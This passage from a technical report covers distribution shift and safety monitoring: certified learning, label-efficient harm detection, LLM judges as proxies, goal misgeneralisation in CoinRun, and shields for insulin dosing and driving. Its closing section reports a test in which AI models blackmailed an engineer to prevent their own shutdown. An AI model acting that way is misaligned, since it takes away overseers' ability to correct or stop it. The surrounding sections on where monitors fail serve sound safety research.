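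The method also needs a lot of data. Each round removes more than a share ε of the target examples, so there can be up to 1/ε rounds. Each round adds a classifier to the description of *S*, which increases the allowance needed for sampling error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs about *d*/ε² examples from each side, where *d* is the VC dimension. With *d* = 1,601, as for the word-based review classifiers discussed earlier, and an ε of 0.1 per cent, it needs about 1.6 billion examples from each side.

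Step 2 can also be too slow to run, because finding the classifier that disagrees most is about as hard as learning from noisy labels, which is intractable for many classes of classifiers.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) reduces the computation by letting the learner reject the target as a whole. The learner again receives labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, but first runs a test on them. If the test accepts, the learner returns a classifier and certifies its error in the target; otherwise it returns nothing. The definition requires the test to accept, with high probability, whenever the two input distributions are identical, which rules out a test that always rejects.

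They give efficient algorithms for some simple classes, including classifiers with one linear boundary, when the source inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. Some of the tests check whether averages of products of features match between the environments. This is much easier than searching a whole class, but the number of averages still grows quickly. With 100 features and products of up to four of them, a test must compare about 4.6 million averages.

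A strict test for distribution shift may reject everything after a small, harmless change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) addresses this with algorithms that tolerate a moderate shift, though only for particular concept classes and source distributions.

The guarantee is strongest when one classifier in the class is right in both environments. Otherwise, the certified error includes a multiple of the joint error λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that their guarantees are the best possible up to constant factors. Operators who use the certificate therefore still depend on λ, which they cannot check without target labels.

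For the same reason, neither kind of refusal protects against concept shift. If yellow hatching has come to mean a pedestrian crossing but looks as it did before, every classifier that fits the old labels will classify it as a robot-only lane, so a search for disagreement finds nothing to refuse. In testable learning, the definition requires the test to accept because the inputs match. As *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* notes, learning is possible only if the source and target labels are related in some way, and operators can confirm that relationship only by labelling some target inputs.

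## Measuring harm after deployment with few labels

Operators can measure the violation rate directly by drawing cases at random from live traffic and having people check each one. This works for any kind of shift and needs no estimate of λ or of importance weights. However, when violations are rare, people have to check many cases.

### How many labels rare harms need

If the true violation rate is *p*, a sample of *n* independent cases contains no violations with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

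$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Confirming a rate below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a violation. For the warehouse robot, with 200 encounters a day, that means reviewing every encounter for 15 days. Confirming this separately for each of ten warehouses, with a 5 per cent risk of error across all ten, takes about 5,300 cases without a violation per warehouse.

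A safe system with a true rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, would fail this test 78 per cent of the time, because a sample of 3,000 cases would contain at least one violation. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact test that tolerates some violations, and calculates the chance that an acceptable system passes it. By the paper's formula, a system with a true rate of 0.05 per cent needs about 19,400 labelled cases for an 80 per cent chance of passing, and passes with up to 12 violations. The number of cases needed depends most on the margin between the true rate and the limit. In one of the paper's examples, which certifies 50 groups at once against an error limit of 10 per cent, each group needs 450 cases if its true error is 5 per cent and 13,407 if it is 9 per cent.

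Noticing a rise is a different task. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection, noticing a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent takes about 8,000 labelled cases by the usual normal approximation. An exact calculation gives about 9,100. Larger rises take far fewer:

| New violation rate (old rate 0.1%) | Labelled cases needed | Violations in that time if operators label one case in fifty |
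|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9,100 | 910 |
| 0.5% | 1,100 | 280 |
| 1% | 300 | 150 |
| 2.1% (the missing vests) | 140 | 150 |

So a modest sample would have revealed the missing vests, which none of the robot's usual instruments detected. The small rise in the first row takes the largest sample to detect, and more violations occur before anyone notices it than with the larger rises.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent, randomly chosen and correctly labelled. Incident reports are not a random sample, and 50 encounters with the same person on the same shift give less information than 50 encounters with different people.

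### Testing continuously

The table describes a single test at a sample size fixed in advance. Operators will want to check the results every day, and repeated checking raises the false-alarm rate, as it does for unlabelled monitors. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard confidence bound designed to be wrong 10 per cent of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they computed it once per sample, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10 per cent.

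Sequential tests avoid the problem, and a betting game shows how. Start with a stake of 1 and bet against the claim that the violation rate is at most 0.1 per cent. Each violation doubles the stake, and each clean case multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, a loss of about 0.1 per cent. If the rate is exactly 0.1 per cent, the bet is fair:

$$0.001\times 2+0.999\times\frac{0.998}{0.999}=1 .$$

If the rate is lower, the bet loses money on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), a fair or losing bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying its stake by 20. Operators who raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value therefore have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check. If the rate doubles to 0.2 per cent, the stake reaches that level after about 8,400 labelled cases on average, so continuous testing requires few extra labels here.

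This bet assumes that operators know the old rate exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a more general method that estimates it:

1. Use a labelled source sample to compute an upper limit *U* on the source error, with at most a probability δ_S of being too low.
2. After each new labelled target case, compute a lower limit *L*ₜ on the average error since deployment. The probability that any limit in the whole sequence is too high is at most δ_T.
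3. Raise an alarm when *L*ₜ exceeds *U* plus a tolerance ε chosen in advance.

If the average target error never exceeds the source error by more than ε, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. With a suitable lower limit, this bound holds even if the target keeps changing, as long as the cases are independent.

Because the method tracks errors instead of inputs, it can avoid raising an alarm over shifts that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits with motion blur, with zigzag lines drawn across them, or moved to one side. Only moving the digits consistently raised the network's error enough to set off the alarm, even though this change makes the least difference to a human reader.

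In another of their experiments, with 1,000 labelled source cases, *U* was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. That gap is acceptable for detecting a five-point fall in accuracy, but it would hide a rise from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent.

A long period of good behaviour also delays the alarm, because the method tracks the average since deployment. Suppose a system has handled 10,000 cases at a violation rate of 0.1 per cent when the rate rises to 0.3 per cent. The average takes another 10,000 cases to pass 0.2 per cent, and the lower limit takes longer still. One solution is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test does. False alarms are then certain eventually, but if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. A δ of 0.00005 therefore guarantees an average of at least 20,000 cases.

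Labels can also arrive late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. If labels for the warehouse took 30 days, the robot would commit about 120 violations before the first label from the new site arrived.

### Using a cheaper judge for most cases

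Operators can label far more cases if a language model does the checking, but its mistakes bias the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the bias using the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which people measure on cases they have labelled themselves. Here sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. The correction is

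$$\text{violation rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless cases. If the true violation rate is 0.1 per cent, the judge flags about 1.1 per cent of all cases, eleven times the true rate, and the correction formula recovers the true rate. But if a shift in the traffic raises the false-flag rate to 1.1 per cent and operators still use the old figure, the corrected estimate doubles to 0.21 per cent. If the false-flag rate falls to 0.9 per cent, the estimate is negative. Measuring the false-flag rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 labelled harmless cases, more than measuring the violation rate directly would take. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the assumptions behind such corrections may hold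 for one monitored model and not for another.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct the judge with fresh labels throughout deployment. At each time step they have *N* unlabelled cases and a much smaller number *n* of labelled ones. A proxy, which can be any other model, supplies a substitute label ỹ for every case. With *f* for the deployed model and ℓ for the loss, the estimated error is

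$$\hat R=\underbrace{\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_j),\tilde y_j\big)}_{\text{proxy, unlabelled cases}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)-\eta\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\Big]}_{\text{correction, labelled cases}} .$$

The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the proxy, and η = 0 uses the true labels alone. For example, suppose η = 1 and the proxy flags errors in 1.5 per cent of the unlabelled cases. It flags errors in 1.2 per cent of the labelled cases, while people find errors in 0.4 per cent of them. The estimate is 1.5 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.7 per cent.

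Both sets of cases come from the same traffic, so the two proxy averages have the same expected value and any bias in the proxy cancels out. Zhang and colleagues then use these estimates in the sequential test in place of averages over labelled cases. The limit on false alarms over the whole deployment is again δ_S + δ_T, regardless of how good the proxy is. The value of η may change over time but can depend only on earlier data.

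In their experiments, each time step provided one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and they allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25 per cent. In an image-classification task with gradually increasing noise, the true error passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a second task, a small language model began to receive questions that were too hard for it, and its error passed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. Better proxies led to earlier alarms. The alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five language models as proxy and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

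These are useful gains, but the errors in these tasks were common. For rare harms, the saving depends heavily on how often the proxy wrongly flags harmless cases. With plenty of unlabelled cases and the best choice of η, the paper's variance formula implies that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the true errors and those the proxy reports. At a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, a proxy that catches nine violations in ten and wrongly flags one harmless case in a thousand saves about 43 per cent of the labels. The saving drops to about 7 per cent if the proxy wrongly flags one harmless case in a hundred, as the judge above did. With η fixed at 1, that second proxy would make the estimate so noisy that operators would need ten times as many labels as with no proxy.

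A proxy that misses the same errors as the model does not reduce the number of labels needed. For example, a second detector trained only on people in orange vests would miss the same people as the robot's own detector. The proxy then finds no errors in either set of cases, and the formula reduces to the average over labelled cases. The estimate is still unbiased, but all the information about people without vests comes from the few labelled cases. If the violation rate is 0.1 per cent and the proxy misses every violation, an estimate from 100 labelled cases will be zero about nine times in ten.

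An uninformative proxy can delay the alarm because, when η is above zero, individual estimates can fall below 0 or above 1, and the test has to allow for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues show that the proxy speeds up detection only if it reduces the variance enough to offset the wider range. They reduce the risk of delay by estimating the best η from the last 60 time steps. In their language-model task, the alarm came 11 to 21 steps earlier with this method than with η = 1.

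### Telling mild shifts from harmful ones

An alarm about the error rate does not identify the cause. If only the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting old data may be enough, but after a concept shift the old labels are wrong. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor designed to distinguish these two cases using weighted conformal test martingales. A martingale here is the running stake in a fair betting game like the one above.

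The monitor first gives each labelled case a score *v* for how badly the model's prediction fits the true label, such as the size of the error in a predicted number. It then compares the score of each new case with those from a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases from before the shift:

$$p=\sum_i w_i\Big[\mathbf 1\{v_i>v_{\text{new}}\}+u\,\mathbf 1\{v_i=v_{\text{new}}\}\Big].$$

The sum runs over the calibration cases and the new case itself, the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. With equal weights, *p* is roughly the share of old cases that the model predicted worse than the new one. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so no bet on its value increases the stake on average. One possible bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 − *p*. A badly predicted case with *p* = 0.05 raises the stake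 by 45 per cent, and a run of such cases soon triggers an alarm.

With equal weights, the monitor also raises alarms over harmless changes in the mix of inputs. Prinster and colleagues therefore run a second test on the inputs alone. When that test finds a change, the main test starts to weight each calibration case by its estimated importance weight. If the mix of inputs is all that has changed and the weights are accurate, *p* is again evenly spread and the stake stops growing. The two tests together suggest a cause, which Prinster and colleagues illustrate with a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age:

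| Test on inputs | Main test | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift | More young adults, who were common in training |
| Change | Alarm | Covariate shift too large to correct by weighting | Patients much older than those in training |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift | A new microbe that is especially severe in children |

The last row covers the yellow hatching that became a pedestrian crossing, a change no unlabelled monitor can detect. Solozobov tested four such monitors on 1.37 million loans and changed only the outcomes, and all four readings stayed exactly the same.

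On medical-spending data with a harmless change in the patients, the unweighted test raised false alarms and the weighted test did not. After a concept shift in the same data, the weighted test needed an average of 116 labelled cases to raise an alarm, compared with 537 for the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. On two other datasets, the averages were 190 against 603 and 173 against 803. The advantage mostly disappeared when both methods used versions that limit how often false alarms occur, rather than the probability of ever raising one. The averages on the three datasets were then 102 against 111, 156 against 154, and 143 against 193.

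These experiments changed the outcomes of many cases at once, and the same bets would work badly for rare harms. If the score records only whether a violation occurred, a rise in the violation rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent lowers the average *p* from 0.5 to 0.4995, far too little for bets of this size to detect. The diagnosis can also go wrong when the new inputs are rare. The test on inputs could easily miss the people without vests, and an alarm from the main test would then look like a concept shift.

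The false-alarm guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem, which had omitted a necessary assumption, and they say the correction does not affect the experiments. The version they tested also reuses one calibration set for every new case, so the values of *p* are not independent. The guarantee then holds only if the calibration set is large enough to match the true distribution of scores exactly.

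### Repairing a classifier after a shift

Once operators know that a shift has done harm, they can make the system answer fewer cases. Priye and colleagues studied this with selective predictors, which answer only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold. The task was to sort requests to a digital assistant by what the user wanted, and some requests were out of scope, fitting none of the categories. Precision is the share of answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of requests that get an answer. The team set thresholds to certify a precision of at least 90 per cent, then changed the traffic.

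In one test, Priye and colleagues raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30 per cent without changing what such requests looked like. Precision under the old thresholds fell to 75.3 per cent. Reweighting the old labelled data to the exact new class frequencies and choosing new thresholds brought precision back to 93.5 per cent, but coverage was only 45.5 per cent. When they instead estimated the frequencies from unlabelled requests, coverage was higher, at 68.7 per cent, but precision was 86.7 per cent, below the target.

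In the other test, they kept the requests the same and turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting could not help because the inputs had not changed. With 5 per cent of these answers altered, new labels restored precision to 91.3 per cent at 51.7 per cent coverage. With 10 per cent altered, no threshold passed the certification test, and the system stopped answering.

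These repairs depend on someone noticing the shift. Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labelled 5 per cent of the traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints. When they altered 2.5 per cent of the answers that were both confident and correct, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3 per cent of the time.

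## Cases in control, driving and medicine

Simulators give the clearest evidence about failed transfer, because researchers can change one feature of an environment and keep everything else the same. On roads and in hospitals, the software, the people and the method for counting failures often change together, so it is much harder to show that a shift caused the harm.

### Perfect in training, fatal on new levels

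A safety prior can also fail in new environments without any distribution shift. Kenton and colleagues trained agents on five-by-five grids, each with one goal square and one lava square. An agent could solve every training grid and still walk into the lava on a new one, and the standard agent sometimes did so even after training on 1,000 grids. The same random process generated all the grids, so the cause was too few training examples rather than a shift. The training score did not reveal the failure, which the researchers found only because they had kept some grids back for testing.

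Averaging the value estimates of nine agents reduced deaths on the grids. So did adding a blocker, a classifier that had learned from the training episodes which moves end in lava. If the blocker rated a proposed move too dangerous, the agent had to try its next choice. But the blocker seems to have rejected safe moves as well. With more than 100 training grids, agents with a blocker solved fewer new grids than agents without one.

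In CoinRun, the platform game with pools of lava, combining five agents by voting or averaging did not significantly reduce deaths. Kenton and colleagues did not test the blocker there. They suspect the results differ from those on the grid because of the delay between a fatal jump and the landing, since on a grid the fatal move comes just one step before the lava.

A filter can deal with such delays by checking whether the agent could still recover. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) built such a filter for a four-legged robot. Before each command, the filter simulates braking and checks that the robot could stop without hitting anything its laser scanner has detected. If it could not, the filter changes the command as little as possible. Because the check uses measured distances, a person in ordinary clothes counts as an obstacle just like one in an orange vest.

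In simulated environments that the robot had not trained in, this raised the success rate by up to 42 percentage points over one earlier method and up to 61 over another. On two real courses, the robot succeeded in 73.3 and 76.7 per cent of runs. The safety proof covers an idealised model of the robot's motion, so on a floor more slippery than the model assumes, the robot could still need more distance to stop than predicted.

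### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created a distribution shift in CoinRun by changing where the coin was placed. In their version, the agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and has to avoid monsters and obstacles on the way. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, but it was in a random place in the test levels. There, the agents mostly ran past it to the end.

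"Move right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in training, just as "orange" and "person" had fitted the warehouse robot's data equally well. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. The coin is a goal, not a safety constraint, and the agents still dodged obstacles competently, so the experiment is evidence about how an agent learns the wrong rule, not about how often such a rule does harm. The shift clearly caused the failure, since only the coin's position changed.

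Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's value estimate, its prediction of the reward still to come, for 950 images with and without a coin in view, and found that the coin made no discernible difference. The estimate was highest just in front of the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times, away from the spot where its value estimate was highest. The policy and the value estimate had learned different wrong rules, so an operator could not have worked out the agent's goal from its value estimate.

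The task score reveals the failure, but not very clearly. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, reports that the agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent would pick up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50 per cent. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the agent was looking for the coin and often failing to reach it.

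*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors notice the moved coin. Whenever a detector raised an alarm, a second agent that had trained on the new levels chose the next action. Five of the detectors measured how unsure the agent was about its own action. Two others were anomaly detectors, which scored how unusual an observation was compared with those from training, one using the raw image and the other using the agent's internal features.

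An operator who tracked how often the agent was unsure would have seen nothing unusual in the new levels. Trinh and colleagues set each alarm threshold at a percentile of the uncertainty values recorded in training, so alarms would have become more frequent if the agent had been less sure of itself. But a threshold meant to flag 20 per cent of training steps also flagged about 20 per cent of steps in the new levels, and other thresholds behaved the same way.

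The agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Every method beat having no help, but none beat asking at random moments. Random requests did clearly better than the five uncertainty measures and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests bring in the expert before the agent has run past the coin.

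To find out why the detectors missed the coin, they trained two more monitors directly on the new levels, which an operator could not normally do. The monitor that received the raw image triggered help requests on 11.4 per cent of steps with the coin in view and none without it. The monitor that received only the agent's internal features triggered them on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without, having learned to respond to ledges instead. This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all, in which case no monitor of those features could detect that it had moved. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for agents that must learn when to request help without interacting with the expert during training.

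More varied training works better than any of these detectors. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level and could then find it wherever it was placed. This remedy takes little extra work, but the designers have to know which feature to vary. Training the warehouse robot around a few people without vests at the first site might have been enough.

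### Insulin advice for new patients

In the diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues, the dynamics change from one patient to another. Every five minutes, a policy recommends insulin and food to a simulated patient, whose glucose should stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The study covers eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, three forms of diabetes and three age groups. Each policy was trained on a single patient, then tested without further training on nine others. These patients differed in hidden traits such as insulin sensitivity, so the same dose in the same situation had a different effect.

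The first two columns of numbers in the table give the percentage of time glucose stayed in range without a shield. The last three give the percentage points a shield added for each form of diabetes.

| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients | Gain, type 1 | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
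| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Seven algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 points, or two to three more hours a day outside the safe range. PCPO did badly even on the patient it had trained on, so its result reflects failed training and isn't evidence about transfer.

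For the other seven, shift is the established cause, because only the patient changed between the two measurements. The policies and the seven-day run length stayed the same. But training on a single patient is an extreme case, and the study does not show how much a policy trained on a hundred patients would lose.

In a clinic, anyone who looked at the glucose readings, which are one of the fourteen numbers the policy receives at every step, would have seen them leave the safe range. The problem was hidden only in the training results. All seven policies met the study's targets on the training patient, with more than 80 per cent of time in range and a clinical risk index below 5, but missed both targets on the new patients.

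Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, which works in three steps:

1. It takes the insulin doses that the policy rates as most likely and pairs each with every possible meal size.
2. For each pair, a learned model predicts the patient's glucose over the coming period. The model adapts to the patient by combining several learned patterns of glucose change, with weights fitted to that patient's own data.
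3. The shield makes a pair less likely if its predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL at any point or rises above a similar upper limit.

If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule favours sugar and discourages insulin, whatever the model predicts.

The shield comes with a conditional theorem. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the period it predicts. If the shield rejects every action whose predicted glucose falls below 70 + ε, then

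$$\Pr\big(\text{lowest true glucose}\ge 70\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The proof is that, with ε = 10, an allowed action has a predicted glucose of at least 80 throughout, so if the prediction is too high by at most 10, the true value is at least 70.

The shield in the experiments falls short of these conditions in several ways. Kwon and colleagues chose the margin of 10 mg/dL because it was about twice the model's typical error of 4.4 on held-out simulated data. On patients the model had not seen, its average error ranged from 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30.0 for children with type 1, and was above 10 in five of the nine groups. These averages include underestimates, which the theorem allows, but errors this large make the assumption doubtful for any small α. The shield's model, like the policies the shield protects, does worse on unfamiliar patients.

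The shield also makes unsafe actions less likely but does not forbid them. Its mildest penalty divides their odds by about 150, so if a policy gives an unsafe action a 99 per cent probability and a safe one 1 per cent, the unsafe action still has a 40 per cent chance after the penalty. The predictive check is off whenever glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range had caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, and a week contains 2,016 decisions.

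Even so, the shield helped most policies. Averaged over the three forms of diabetes, it recovered roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of what CPO, CRPO, PPO-Lag and RCPO had lost on new patients, but less than half of what the other three working algorithms had lost. With CUP and PCPO, time in range fell slightly for type 1 patients. Kwon and colleagues explain that the shield can only adjust what a policy proposes, so it does little for a poor one. In patients without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable under three algorithms, probably because of sudden rescue meals.

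A simpler shield with fixed glucose thresholds did worse overall than the predictive shield but better against low glucose, the most urgent danger. For type 1 patients under CPO, the simpler shield cut the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4 to 1.8 per cent, while the predictive shield cut it to 5.5 per cent. But the simpler shield raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.3 to 7.1 per cent, and the predictive shield did not raise it. A single score for time in range does not show this trade-off between the two harms.

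All of these results come from simulated patients who followed every accepted recommendation. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the shield's forecasts.

### A hospital sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes hospital records software, built a widely used sepsis alarm using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three US health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

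*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the alarm went off in 18 per cent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. A missed case produces no alert, so staff who watched only the alerts could not have counted the misses. The researchers found them by comparing old scores with a definition of sepsis applied to the records afterwards.

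A shift between hospitals may have contributed, but this comparison does not establish that, because accuracy was also measured differently. Wong and colleagues used a different definition of sepsis and counted only scores from before its onset. When they also included scores from the first three hours after onset, the area under the curve rose to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported.

Later evaluations support both explanations. Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found areas under the curve from 0.55 to 0.73, so the site matters. Kamran and colleagues (2024), again at Michigan, counted only scores from before doctors began testing for or treating sepsis, and accuracy fell to about the level of chance. They suspect that the model partly detects signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Even without a shift, such a model can look accurate in any hospital's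 records but fail to warn doctors in time.

Researchers do attribute another failure of the same alarm to shift. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe how the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alarm off in April 2020. It kept going off for the many pandemic patients whose fever did not come from bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) reports that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Staff noticed this failure quickly because the alerts interrupted their work. They would have had less reason to notice a shift that made the alarm miss more cases, because there would have been fewer alerts.

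### Waymo vehicles and school buses

Drivers in the US generally have to wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Vehicles operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, sometimes did not wait. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its first investigation into this, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October 2025, citing media reports. One of these was a video from Atlanta, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

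In Austin, Texas, the evidence came from cameras on the buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter that cited 19 documented incidents in the city. Education Week (2026) reported that the school district had documented 23 by late January 2026. The public record of these failures thus came from outside Waymo, and it does not show what the company's own monitoring had detected.

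According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. In these cases the vehicles had begun to respond correctly, and the error was in the decision to move again. This differs from the failure of a robot that does not recognise a person without a vest.

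*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. This suggests a change in the software at least as much as a change in the roads.

Waymo said it had updated all the affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. On 12 January 2026, a vehicle stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote human agent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating this and similar incidents and has not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370 reported a further case on 25 March in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

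In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, as Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. It came only about three months after the first affected release, and nearly a year had passed since, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the fix had halved their rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny, but an incident does not always lead to a citation.

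No regulator has attributed the incidents to a distribution shift. The new inquiry is meant to find the cause of the later incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. So far, the case shows that a safety behaviour failed and that failures continued after a repair, but it doesn't show why.

One possible protection is to enforce explicit traffic rules separately from the learned driving model. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard that enforces five such rules on a trained driving agent in simulation. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. When a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that breaks none. On a benchmark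 of unusual scenes, the agent's success rate rose by 15 per cent, and safety-critical collisions fell by up to 53 per cent.

The agent's overall driving score did not change, so an operator who compared only that score would have missed a large difference in collisions. The guard also has to recognise a situation before it can apply a rule, and it relies mostly on the output of the same network that drives the car. If the network fails to detect a red light, the rule for red lights has no effect. The guard protects better against hitting obstacles because it also uses radar to check for any solid object in the vehicle's path. None of the five rules covers a stopped school bus.

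Operators can also keep a system out of environments where it has failed, as Waymo did in 2026 after two other defects. According to NHTSA, the software could let a vehicle slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a repair. According to a separate NHTSA recall, Waymo restricted freeway driving after finding that its vehicles could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed.

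## Cases in language models moved from chat to tool use

Waymo could keep its vehicles off roads where they had failed, but developers of language models have mostly expanded what their models do, giving tools to models that learned safety in conversation. A tool call is a structured command, such as one to send an email or read a database record, which the surrounding software carries out. The move to tools is mainly covariate shift. Leaking a patient's file does the same harm through a database export as in a chat reply, but the model now reads long instructions, lists of tools and the results of its own earlier actions. Its mistakes can also take effect before anyone reads them.

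### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies as agents in fictional workplaces that confronted them with ethical dilemmas. Some models did serious harm, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Claude 4, Anthropic's newest model family at the time, was one of them. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published their account of the cause. They had considered three explanations:

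- The safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- Training for other skills had produced it as a side effect.
- The safety training had left a gap, and in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had picked up from its pretraining text.

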